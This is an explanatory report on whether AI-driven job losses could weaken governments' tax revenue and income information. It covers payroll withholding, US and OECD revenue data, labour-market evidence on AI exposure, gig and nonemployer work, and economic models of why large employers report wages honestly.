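# Will an AI-driven decline in wage employment weaken governments' ability to collect tax and information?

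## How governments collect tax on wages, and what could change

Governments in rich countries collect most income tax through employers, who deduct it from each wage payment and report the wages to the tax authority. This works only for people who have employers. AI systems can now do a growing range of office work, and economists disagree about whether this will reduce the number of jobs. If it does, more of people's income may come from freelance work or returns on assets, neither of which passes through an employer. Governments might then collect less tax and know less about who earns what. Both losses could affect the oversight of AI, because governments need funds, staff and information to test AI systems, inspect their developers and enforce rules.

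### From payslip to annual return

Wage employment here means work for an employer who pays a wage or salary through a payroll. *Publication 15*, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) guide for employers, sets out how tax is collected on that pay in 2026. If an employee earns $6,000 a month, the employer uses a form the employee has filled in, the W-4, to work out how much income tax to withhold, say $600. The employer also withholds the employee's share of the two payroll taxes that fund public pensions and health care for older people, 6.2 percent for social security ($372) and 1.45 percent for Medicare ($87). The employee receives $4,941. The employer then adds $459 from its own funds to match the employee's payroll taxes and sends the government $1,518 by electronic transfer, on a monthly or semiweekly schedule.

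Under withholding, the payer deducts the tax and sends it to the government, and the recipient gets the rest. Each quarter the employer also files a return with its total wages and tax. After the end of the year it files a Form W-2 for every employee, gives the employee a copy, and must reconcile the W-2s with the quarterly totals. It must also report each new employee to a state registry. Third-party reporting is when an employer, bank, platform or other outside party tells the tax authority what someone earned.

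The employee's annual return adds little. It repeats the W-2 figures, applies deductions and credits, and settles any difference between the tax owed and the amount withheld. If the year's tax comes to $7,000 and the employer has withheld $7,200, the employee gets $200 back. Refunds are the usual outcome. The IRS's *Returns filed, taxes collected and refunds issued* reports 116.9 million refunds to individuals in fiscal 2025, worth $516.4 billion, or about $4,400 each. Part of that sum is credits for parents and low earners. Most wage earners therefore get money by filing a return, which probably helps explain why they file.

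### The same income without an employer

The same person could instead earn $72,000 a year as a freelance designer who uses AI systems to draft the work and find clients. This is AI-mediated self-employment, in which people work for themselves while AI systems do much of the work or find and serve the customers. Nobody withholds tax from the designer's income. The designer pays income tax in instalments and owes both the employer and employee halves of the Social Security and Medicare taxes.

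How much the IRS learns about a freelance designer's income depends on who the clients are. A business that pays a freelancer $2,000 or more in 2026 must report the payments on a Form 1099-NEC, but a household that hires the designer files nothing. If the designer earns $45,000 from business clients above the threshold, $12,000 from smaller business jobs and $15,000 from households, the 1099-NECs cover $45,000 of the $72,000 total. Card processors and online platforms also report some payments, under their own thresholds. The rest is self-reported income, which the tax authority knows of only if the taxpayer declares it. The designer's costs are also largely self-reported, and inventing a dollar of costs lowers the tax bill as much as hiding a dollar of sales.

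The reporting threshold for payments to freelancers was $600 until the end of 2025, when a tax law that Congress had passed that summer raised it. Since January 2026, clients have therefore not had to report some freelance income to the IRS, although nobody had changed how they worked. The same rules also require clients to withhold 24 percent of a freelancer's fee in certain cases, chiefly when the freelancer has not supplied a valid taxpayer number. This "backup withholding" means American law already has a way to withhold tax from people who are not employees, though it applies only as an exception.

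Shareholders earn capital income, which comes from owning things and includes profits, dividends, interest, rents and gains on assets. If the designer's old employer, a large listed company, replaces its designers with AI and makes more profit, it pays corporate income tax on that profit. If it pays a dividend, the shareholder's broker reports the amount to the IRS but normally withholds nothing from a US resident. If it keeps the profit and the share price rises, the shareholder owes no tax on the gain until the shares are sold. The IRS can see this income fairly well, but the law taxes it later than wages, and often at a lower rate. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a Washington research group, wants Congress to stop wealthy shareholders from paying less on investment income than other Americans pay on income from work.

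The IRS has much poorer information about the income of people who own pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxed on the owners' personal returns rather than at the company level. The business sends the IRS a statement of each owner's share, but in a small firm the owner who receives the statement also controls the books behind it, so it is hardly an independent check.

The IRS measures misreporting with the net misreporting percentage, the amount of a type of income that taxpayers misreport as a share of the correct amount. For tax years 2014–2016, it put this at 1 percent for income subject to both reporting and withholding, 6 percent for income subject to reporting alone, and 55 percent for income subject to little or no reporting.

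### What a government can collect and what it can know

Fiscal capacity is a government's ability to collect the taxes its laws impose. Informational capacity is its ability to know who earns what, where and from whom. Payroll supplies both, but a government can have one without the other. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) explains that the US Treasury cannot tell income tax from payroll tax when employers' deposits arrive. The Treasury estimates the split and corrects it once tax returns come in; in 2024 the correction moved $34 billion. Many countries withhold tax on capital gains at a flat rate, and their tax authorities may never get the details. A government can also have the information without the money, as when a taxpayer reports everything and then does not pay.

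The usual measure of failures to collect tax is the tax gap, the difference between the tax people legally owe and the tax they pay on time. The IRS (2024) projected a gap of $696 billion for 2022, about 15 percent of the tax due. Understated income and overstated deductions on returns filed on time made up $539 billion of it, late or missing returns $63 billion, and tax that people reported but did not pay on time $94 billion. The IRS expected late payments and enforcement to reduce the gap to $606 billion.

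The IRS projected these numbers from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, assuming that people's behaviour had not changed since. It also warns that the numbers do not fully cover corporate income tax, business income that passes through to owners, or digital assets, because data are lacking. The official measure is therefore weakest for several kinds of income that would grow if business and capital income replaced wages.

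A country's total tax revenue is a poor guide to its fiscal capacity. In 2023, high-income countries collected an average of 31 percent of national output in tax and low-income countries 13 percent, according to *Tax revenue context*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Capacity surely accounts for part of that difference. But the United States collects about 26 percent and Denmark about 45 percent, and that gap is not due to an inability to tax.

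### How much revenue comes from work

*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, found that individual income and payroll taxes supplied 84 percent of US federal revenue in 2024. The share was the same in fiscal 2025, when individual income tax raised $2,656 billion and payroll tax $1,748 billion of the $5,235 billion total, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Corporate income tax raised $452 billion, under 9 percent of the total.

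Individual income tax falls on dividends, capital gains, pensions and pass-through profits as well as wages, and those sources would not disappear along with wages, so Price and Suresh are too broad in describing both of the big taxes as collected from labour income. A narrower measure is the money that employers send in. *IRS Data Affirms Payroll’s Vital Role in Nation’s Tax System*, from PayrollOrg, the trade association for payroll staff, puts this at more than $3.5 trillion of the $5.3 trillion the IRS collected in fiscal 2025, almost 67 percent. The count is before refunds, many of which return withheld tax to wage earners, so the net share is probably a little lower. Two-thirds is still a very large share, and it is a better estimate than 84 percent of how much revenue depends on payrolls.

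No shortfall has appeared so far. The CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) estimated that federal receipts in the first eight months of fiscal 2026 were 5 percent higher than a year earlier, with income and payroll taxes up and corporate tax down.

Other rich countries also rely on taxing work, in different ways. The figures below, from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), are percentages of total tax revenue across all levels of government in 2023.

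| | Personal income tax | Social security contributions | Corporate income tax | Taxes on consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40.0 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 16.6 |
| United Kingdom | 30.2 | 19.1 | 9.7 | 30.2 |
| Germany | 26.4 | 38.4 | 6.0 | 26.7 |
| Denmark | 57.2 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 28.2 |
| Chile | 9.3 | 5.6 | 25.3 | 54.2 |
| OECD average | 23.7 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 31.3 |

The OECD (2025) had 29 countries split their personal income tax receipts by source of income. Tax on employees' pay averaged 6.0 percent of national output, or about 70 percent of the 8.6 percent raised by personal income tax. Self-employment brought in 0.9 percent and capital income 0.5 percent. If the 70 percent share holds across the OECD, income tax on wages provides about a sixth of all tax revenue, and adding social security contributions brings the total to about 42 percent. This estimate is rough because some contributions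 come from the self-employed, but it supports the view in the OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) that labour income is the main financing base for social protection in most countries.

Between 2011 and 2023, the share of personal income tax that came from wages fell in 19 of the 29 countries, and the share from capital rose in 18 of the 28 that could measure it. Tax on wages still grew relative to national output in 18 countries over that period, so the wage share fell mostly because tax from other sources grew faster.

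### Revenue as a sum

A simple formula helps to keep two kinds of loss apart. Let Y be the amount of a given type of income, t the average tax rate on it, and s the share of it that reaches the tax authority's books. Revenue is the sum over all types of income:

R = Σ (Y × t × s)

Before $100 of income moves out of wages, it yields $29.70 in tax, assuming that wages are taxed at 30 percent and 99 percent of them are reported. The 30 percent rate is realistic for rich countries: tax on a single worker with an average wage came to 35.1 percent of employment costs across the OECD in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026).

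If the $100 becomes corporate profit, taxed at 15 percent and reported as fully as wages, revenue falls to $14.85. The 15 percent rate is based on Price and Suresh's estimate that corporate rates would have to roughly double to match those on labour. This loss is the tax-base effect, which occurs when income moves to a form taxed at a lower rate. If the $100 instead becomes freelance income, taxed at the same 30 percent as wages but only 45 percent reported, revenue falls to $13.50. The whole loss in this case is the compliance effect, because the income has moved to a form that is easier to hide.

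A lower tax rate and lower reporting can occur together. If $100 of income moves to a form that is taxed at 15 percent and only 45 percent reported, it yields $6.75 in tax, a loss of $22.95. Changing the rate first in the calculation attributes $14.85 of the loss to the tax base and $8.10 to compliance. Changing reporting first makes the split $6.75 and $16.20. Both splits are valid, and they differ because the state loses less revenue from hidden income when the rate on it is low. Any single figure for "compliance loss" therefore depends on the order used, whether or not the study states it.

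The distinction matters because parliaments can correct a tax-base effect by changing rates. Raising the rate on unreported income does much less, and may encourage people to hide more.

People also deliberately move income from one form to another, which can lower the wage share of tax without any new technology. According to the OECD, the wage share of personal income tax in the Netherlands fell from 64.2 to 56.0 percent in a single year, 2023, because owners of closely held companies paid themselves profits ahead of a tax reform. The OECD counts those payments as self-employment income.

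The split leaves out tax that people report but don't pay, which does not show up in s. It also leaves out changes in total income. AI may raise output enough to make up for a lower average rate. Alternatively, competition may push down the price of AI services until much of the replaced wage income reaches people as cheaper goods, which are not taxed as income. Price and Suresh find that such a fall in prices could cut federal revenue further.

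### Four links

The worry behind this question depends on four claims: wage employment shrinks, the income moves to forms that tax authorities see less well, governments fail to adapt, and oversight of AI suffers as a result. Any one of them could be false. If each had an independent 50% chance of being true, all four would hold one time in sixteen. But the claims are not independent, because a government that has lost revenue has more reason to adapt and less money to do it with.

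Economists dispute whether wage employment will shrink. In *The future of tax policy*, written for the Brookings Institution, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that AI threatens traditional tax bases by reducing demand for human labour. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, thinks this highly unlikely. It argues that the tax base would erode only if the labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital, fell dramatically for many years, and it expects most displaced workers to find new occupations. This argument is stronger on the size of the tax base than on tax compliance. If a laid-off designer goes freelance at the same income, the labour share need not change, but the income no longer goes through an employer's payroll.

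Even if payrolls shrink, the income may shift to the profits of a few large AI companies with audited accounts, which any tax authority could easily see and tax. Any loss of revenue would then come almost entirely from the change in the tax base. Revenue could still fall, so the later steps in the argument do not strictly depend on income becoming harder to see.

Governments may also adapt. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, lists wider third-party reporting and withholding among lawmakers' options in *The Federal Tax Gap*. Price and Suresh would shift taxation toward companies and particular goods. Legislatures sometimes reduce reporting instead, as with the higher reporting threshold of 2026.

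The link between weaker government finances and weaker oversight of AI is the least direct in this argument. An office that tests AI models costs very little compared with federal revenue of $5.2 trillion, and a government short of money could protect the office's budget or charge developers for the work. A well-funded government could also neglect oversight. The case for a link is stronger where oversight depends on information in payroll records, such as who works for whom and at what pay, because borrowing can make up for lost revenue but not for lost records.

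## What labour statistics show about wage employment

The number of wage jobs in the United States has barely changed in recent months, but workers' share of income has fallen to a record low, and employers are hiring fewer young people for the kinds of office work that AI can do. The falling labour share mainly affects the tax base, because more income goes to capital. Income becomes harder for the tax authority to see when people leave payrolls for self-employment, but the evidence that AI is causing this move is weak.

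### The labour share

The share of output that goes to workers in US businesses outside farming was lower in the second quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The Commerce Department publishes a different measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of national income. According to *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), a report on the small news site Main Street Independent, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which that share was below half.

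The Commerce figure covers only employees' compensation, while the bureau's figure also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. If a designer on a $72,000 salary goes freelance and earns the same amount, the Commerce share falls and the bureau's share should hardly change. A widening gap between the two shares could therefore be an early sign that people are moving off payrolls, but it could also widen for other reasons, because the measures use different totals for income and output.

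The long-run record of the labour share is the best support for ITIF's doubts about an eroding tax base. The think tank calculates that the share fell by an average of 0.1 percent a year over 73 years and mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023. It seems to mean percentage points, since a drop from 64 to 57 over 73 years is about 0.1 points a year. The decline was slow and mostly came before generative AI existed, which is a good reason not to blame AI for all of today's record low. But ITIF's data stop in 2023, so they can't be used to tell whether the decline has since sped up. The 52.8 percent figure and ITIF's 57 percent probably come from different series, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of recent decline. The 73-year average also hides timing, because it would be the same if the whole drop had happened in the last ten years.

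The arithmetic of the labour share shows how it can fall without anyone losing a job:

labour share = (hourly compensation × hours) / (price × output) = unit labour cost / price

Unit labour cost is what employers pay workers for each unit of output. It rose 1.4 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, so the labour share must have fallen because businesses raised prices by more than that. Hourly compensation fell 0.1 percent after inflation over the same year. If AI helps the same staff produce more and their pay does not keep up, income shifts to owners while every worker stays on the payroll and withholding works as before. Profits that rise for unrelated reasons also lower the labour share, so the record low is not by itself evidence about AI.

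### Jobs and unemployment

U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Labor Department also lowered its job counts for September and October by a combined 78,000. The September gain shrank from 60,000 to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), an automated copy of the official data. Revisions that large make a loss of 6,000 indistinguishable from no change.

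Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell to 4.0 percent because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, thinks the economy is at or near full employment and few idle people remain to hire, which would explain why payrolls are flat. Wage growth does not fit this explanation well. Wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, and employers who are short of workers usually have to raise pay faster than that.

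AI does not appear to explain the largest job losses in November, which were in leisure and hospitality (31,000), transport and warehousing (13,000) and government (12,000). Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs, which Rainey attributes partly to investment in AI. Building data centres and equipment creates payroll jobs, at least while the work lasts.

The unemployment rate is a poor test of whether people are leaving payrolls, because it comes from a household survey that counts self-employed people as employed. The job count comes from employers, so a laid-off designer who starts freelancing lowers it by one without raising unemployment. In principle, millions of people could move from payrolls to self-employment while the unemployment rate stayed at 4 percent.

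### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how far language models could do an occupation's tasks. They then tracked employment in each group, by age, from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

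Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 percent, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no widespread displacement in the payroll data. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15 percent on data up to July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

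Employers produced this gap by hiring less. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often after 2022 than before, as did young workers elsewhere. Layoff announcements are therefore a bad measure of the change, because they leave out the graduates a company did not hire. They can also overstate job losses from AI. Announced cuts are plans that may include unfilled vacancies or staff in other countries, and a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

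A high exposure rating means that AI could do much of an occupation's work, which may make workers redundant or more productive. To separate the two effects, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on requests to its model Claude, which distinguish handing over a task from asking for help with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in the measure of handed-over tasks. The measure of help had no clear effect on this group, and among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with slightly faster employment growth. This age pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or a general hiring slump would not obviously produce it.

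This evidence falls short of proof, and the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations depends on what the comparison holds constant. The table below gives that gap in percentage points from November 2022 to June 2026, for firms that appear in the data from 2018. As a rough rule, a gap smaller than twice its standard error could be due to chance.

| Adjusting for | Ages 22–25 | Standard error, ages 22–25 | Ages 26–30 | Ages 35–40 |
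|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 | −4.8 | +0.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 | −6.2 | −1.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 | −6.6 | +1.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.3 |
| All of these | −8.0 | 5.7 | −4.4 | +1.4 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and education explains about half. Adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect, because generative AI is best at the formal knowledge that universities teach. But graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, in which case the smaller, adjusted estimate is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range.

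Timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT appeared. The relative position of the most exposed fifth has fallen about 30 points from its 2020 peak. About 13 of those points only reversed the earlier boom, but the other 17 took exposed jobs below their 2018 and 2019 position, which a simple return to normal would not explain.

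A third doubt is whether ADP's clients resemble the rest of the economy. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in ADP's data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. The survey gap is small enough that the true figure could be zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23.1 points in ADP and 21.3 in the survey. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than unexposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the disagreement. Young people who would once have joined banks and software firms may also now be doing office work in hospitals and schools, in which case they still have employers who withhold tax.

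Even if AI caused all of the shortfall, it would be small relative to total payrolls. The exposed occupations held about 57 percent of the jobs of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, so a 19 percent shortfall means roughly 12 missing jobs for every 100 the age group held. This group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the missing jobs are little more than 1 percent of all jobs, and a smaller share of wages because young workers earn less. The finding matters more as an early sign, because young people who never get a first job may be less likely to get the senior jobs they would have moved into. The gap for workers in their late twenties is already negative, though too uncertain to rely on.

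### Where people go instead

ITIF bases its optimism about displaced workers on earlier waves of automation, and the ADP data partly support it. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones, leaving total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 about 2 percent lower than in November 2022. Employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent, so some young people are missing from the payrolls. They may be studying, working for firms outside the sample, freelancing, or neither working nor studying. The sample has few firms with fewer than ten employees, and new firms cannot enter it. The data therefore cannot show whether a graduate has joined a start-up, and still has tax withheld, or is finding clients online.

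Governments lose revenue when people leave the labour force, but these people have no earnings to hide from the tax authority. The fall of 1 million in the US labour force is probably due mostly to retirement and lower immigration, and its size limits how much AI could have contributed.

Self-employment would matter most for compliance, and estimates of how many people are self-employed differ by a factor of two. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the number of self-employed Americans at about 16.5 million, citing the Current Population Survey, a household survey. *Business Owners and the Self-Employed*, a Census Bureau working paper, counts 33 million business owners and self-employed people. The household survey covers people's main job, so it misses an employee who designs logos in the evening. Some contractors also describe themselves as employees because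 of how standard questions are worded. Business records include the evening designer but cannot show whether the work is a living or a hobby.

The official count of businesses without employees comes from tax returns. The Census Bureau (2026) reports that these firms made up 78.4 percent of all US business establishments in 2023 and took in nearly $1.8 trillion. Morris County EDC's *Census Bureau Data Tell the Small Business Story*, a repost by a New Jersey development agency, puts their number at 30,427,808. Average receipts were therefore about $59,000 before costs, so many of these businesses would not support a household.

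The number of nonemployer businesses has been growing for a long time. *Nonemployer Statistics (NES)*, a guide from the Gig Economy Data Hub, reports that it rose 25 percent between 2015 and 2023, from 24 million to 30 million, while the whole workforce grew by 9 percent. Transport and warehousing accounted for about 40 percent of the increase, growing from 1.5 million to 4 million, probably because of drivers and couriers who get work through apps. Software assigns their trips, so these jobs are AI-mediated in a loose sense, but the growth did not come from language models taking over office work.

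Tax records show the same pattern in more detail. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012–2023* (Garin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses the forms that platforms and business clients send to the IRS. About 5.8 million people had platform income in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2019. The number of other freelancers who received these forms fell over the same period. Overall, the share of the workforce doing such contract work rose by a little over 0.5 percentage points by 2023. The shift towards platforms may even help the tax authority, because one platform can report what it pays millions of drivers far more easily than thousands of small clients can report what they pay.

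Most platform workers use the work to supplement other income. Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2022) found in *Is Gig Work Changing the Labor Market?* that about 12 percent of the 2018 workforce did some contract-based gig work. Excluding app-based driving, which is usually a second source of income, the proportion who relied on gig work as their main job had stayed roughly constant. An evening driver who keeps a day job still has an employer who withholds tax on most of their income.

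Tax data can also overcount self-employment. The number of people who declared self-employment income without any matching form from a client rose between 2012 and 2023. Garin, Jackson and Koustas, in *New gig work or changes in reporting?*, trace the earlier rise in declared self-employment to people with low earnings who qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit. The credit initially grows with income, so a parent with very low pay can gain by declaring more. Some of the extra income probably comes from real work that people would otherwise have left off their returns, and some may not exist. A rise in self-employment on tax returns therefore does not establish that more people are working for themselves or that the cash economy is growing.

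Self-employment is not rising in every country. In the United Kingdom, the number of self-employment jobs fell 14 percent, from about 4.69 million in late 2019 to 4.04 million in late 2025, according to official figures reported by the software vendor Zintego. Generative AI spread through British offices during the second half of that period. If it pushed many people into freelancing, other forces more than offset the effect.

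### One-person companies that use AI

One person using AI systems can now do work that used to need a small team, such as writing software, handling customers and keeping accounts. International Business Times' *AI Revolution Helps Fuel Surge In US Small Business Formation* (2026) reports record numbers of new businesses and cites economists who say that AI has made starting one cheaper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that new business applications are well above their pre-pandemic level, and cite early research finding that start-ups built around AI have smaller, more senior staffs. But filing an application costs little, and many applications never lead to a working business.

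The boom also started too early for AI to have caused it. The number of businesses without employees grew by 4.9 percent in 2021 and 4.7 percent in 2022, the fastest rates in nearly two decades, according to the Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025). OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of 2022, and growth slowed to 2.1 percent in 2023.

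AI systems were much weaker in 2023 than in late 2026, so slow growth then is little reassurance about what may be happening now. The official count cannot yet settle the question. *Census Bureau Releases 2024 Nonemployer Statistics* (2026) is dated 29 September 2026, almost two years after the end of the year it covers, because the bureau has to wait for IRS records. On the same timetable, the 2026 count will appear in autumn 2028. Even that count will classify businesses only by industry, place, legal form and size, not by whether they run on AI.

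## Why income paid by large employers is easy to tax

If people left payrolls for small AI-assisted businesses, the amount of revenue governments lost would depend on why people pay tax on wages. Withholding only partly explains this, because an employer could report low wages, withhold too little tax and share the saving with its staff. Large employers in rich countries rarely do this, and one explanation is that too many people would know about it.

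### Why the standard model predicts more cheating

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard model of tax evasion in 1972, and Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) still call it the basic economic model of compliance. In *The Theory of Tax Evasion*, Sandmo (2005) compares the taxpayer's decision to an investor's choice of portfolio, where declared income is the safe asset and hidden income is a risky one that pays more unless the tax authority finds it.

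Suppose a tax evader has a probability p of being caught, and the fine is a share q of the evaded tax. Each dollar of tax evaded saves $1, but the evader must pay (1 + q) dollars if caught, so evasion is profitable on average when p(1 + q) is less than 1. An article from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, gives an example with a 7 percent chance of detection and a fine of $200 on $1,000 of evaded tax. The expected gain is 0.93 × $1,000 − 0.07 × $200, or $916.

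Fear of a bad outcome does not explain why so few people take this bet. Someone who earns $100,000 and owes $30,000 in tax keeps $70,000 by being honest, $100,000 by hiding everything successfully and $64,000 if caught. At the same odds, declaring even part of the income is worthwhile only for someone who values an extra dollar 66 times as much at $64,000 as at $100,000 (0.93 ÷ (0.07 × 0.2)), and few people are that cautious.

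Economists have mostly offered two explanations for why people evade less tax than the standard model predicts, according to Eide, von Simson and Strøm (2010), in *Rank Dependent Utility, Tax Evasion and Labor Supply*. People may not weigh risks as the model assumes, or ethics and fear of stigma may keep them honest. Neither explains why Americans misreport a much larger share of the income that nobody else reports to the IRS than of their wages. Many people earn both kinds of income, and their conscience is presumably the same for each. Some of the difference may arise because people willing to cheat choose self-employment, but this is unlikely to account for all of it.

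An employee who hides a salary is more likely to be caught than the audit rate suggests, because the IRS has a W-2 for every employee and would quickly notice the missing income. But this does not explain why employers report salaries truthfully. As the economist Gideon Yaniv pointed out in 1992, employer reporting achieves nothing if the employer and the employee agree on the same false figure.

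### How employees keep an employer honest

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, built a model to explain why agreements to underreport pay fail in large firms. In the model, a firm's N employees decide together how much pay to report, and the tax authority cannot detect a false report unless someone inside the firm reveals the true records. If all the employees could commit to never revealing the records, they would report no pay and share the tax they saved.

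A firm of any size needs accurate records to run its business, however, and many employees see them. One of them may fall out with the boss, have a guilty conscience or show an inspector the wrong file. Let e be the chance that any one employee reveals the records. All N employees keep the secret with probability (1 − e)^N, so the chance that the secret gets out is:

P = 1 − (1 − e)^N

If it does get out, the employees pay the evaded tax plus a fine of q times that amount. Each dollar of hidden tax saves $1 and costs (1 + q) × P on average, so cheating stops paying when (1 + q) × P reaches 1, which is the same as:

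(1 − e)^N ≤ q / (1 + q)

Below this threshold the firm hides all its pay, and above it the firm hides none. The threshold does not depend on the tax rate, which scales the gain from evasion and the penalty equally. It does not depend on an audit rate either, because the authority audits only when someone reports the evasion. Firms can therefore report honestly even when audit rates are low and fines are modest.

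Suppose each employee has a 1 percent chance of revealing the firm's records (e = 0.01), and a firm that is caught owes the evaded tax plus a fine of half that amount (q = 0.5). In a firm of 200, the chance that at least one employee reveals them is 87 percent. Each dollar of hidden tax then costs the firm $1.30 on average, so it reports honestly. In a firm of 20, the chance is 18 percent and the average cost is 27 cents, so the firm cheats. Cheating stops being profitable at 110 employees, when the chance that everyone keeps quiet falls to one in three.

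The threshold depends heavily on the assumed values. The table gives the smallest number of employees at which honest reporting pays.

| Chance that an employee reveals the records | Fine of 20% | Fine of 50% | Fine of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,791 | 1,099 | 693 |
| 1% | 179 | 110 | 69 |
| 5% | 35 | 22 | 14 |

Multiplying the fine by five cuts the threshold by about 60 percent, while multiplying e by ten cuts it by about 90 percent. But e is harder to estimate than the fine. It probably differs a great deal between a family restaurant and an insurance company, so the threshold of 110 in the main example is an illustration rather than an estimate. That threshold falls to 37 if the authority can reopen a return for three years and each employee has a new 1 percent chance of talking each year.

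Kleven and colleagues also consider a government that gives employees who report hidden pay a share of the tax and fines it recovers. An informant owes back taxes and a fine on their own hidden pay, so reporting is worthwhile only if the reward exceeds that amount. In a firm where ten employees hide equal amounts, each accounts for 10 percent of the total, so a 15 percent reward is enough to make one of them report. At that rate, no firm with seven or more employees can keep an agreement to hide pay, and at 30 percent no firm with four or more can.

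The IRS pays informants rewards of 15 to 30 percent, but Kleven and colleagues note that it does so only when the evasion exceeds $2 million, which excludes most small firms. Informants may also lose their jobs and friends, so real firms would have to be larger than these numbers imply for rewards to work.

So far, every employee has known what the firm reports for everyone. In another version of the model, each employee knows only their own pay, and only the owner knows everyone's. Only employees whose pay is under-reported can then expose the firm, so it under-reports the pay of a few and reports the rest honestly. It chooses the highest paid, because hiding a large salary saves more tax for each person who might talk. If e = 0.01, q = 0.5 and the top earners all get the same pay, the firm does best by under-reporting the pay of 47 employees, whether it has 500 or 50,000. That is 9 percent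 of the staff in the smaller firm and 0.1 percent in the larger one.

In this version, large firms therefore still report nearly all their wages. Kleven and colleagues think it also fits how large companies evade tax in practice, mostly by hiding profits in illegal shelters that only a few accountants understand.

### Evidence on firm size

The most direct evidence comes from Denmark, where the tax agency audited 1,650 randomly chosen firms in 2007 on their 2006 taxes. Kleven and colleagues found that detected evasion fell steeply as the number of employees rose, from a high of 4.7 percent of sales in firms with no employees. Profit is usually only part of sales, so this could be a much larger share of the income the owners should have declared. Actual evasion was probably higher, because auditors miss more in small firms that keep few records.

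Because the firms were audited at random, the higher evasion among small firms does not come from auditors targeting firms they suspected. But small firms also handle more cash, sell more to households and cluster in different industries, so the audits do not prove that having employees makes firms more honest. The audits also cannot show where the threshold is, since the top size group starts at 21 employees. Evasion already fell with size among firms smaller than that, which fits the model only if e is well above 1 percent or something else about larger firms also discourages cheating.

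Across 59 countries, those where the share of workers in firms with at least ten employees is 10 percentage points higher tend to collect about 3.3 percentage points more of GDP in tax. This correlation is weaker evidence than the Danish audits, because rich countries have both large firms and large governments for many reasons.

Mexico is a harder test because its employers have under-reported pay on a large scale. In *Enlisting Employees in Improving Payroll-Tax Compliance*, Kumler, Verhoogen and Frías (2023) compared the wages firms reported to the social security agency with the take-home pay workers gave in a household survey. They could not match individuals, so they compared the two sources for men grouped by city, industry, age and firm size. Their 1990 estimates, converted here from logarithms, imply the following ratios of firm-reported pay to survey pay.

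| Employees in the firm | Reported pay as a share of survey pay (medians) | The same (means) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 48% | 60% |
| 11–50 | 65% | 68% |
| 51–100 | 73% | 73% |
| 101–250 | 74% | 77% |
| More than 250 | 84% | 80% |

Reporting improved with firm size, as the model predicts, but even firms with more than 250 employees reported only about four-fifths of what their workers said they took home. Some of this gap may be survey error. If most of it is evasion, a large workforce does not guarantee honest reporting.

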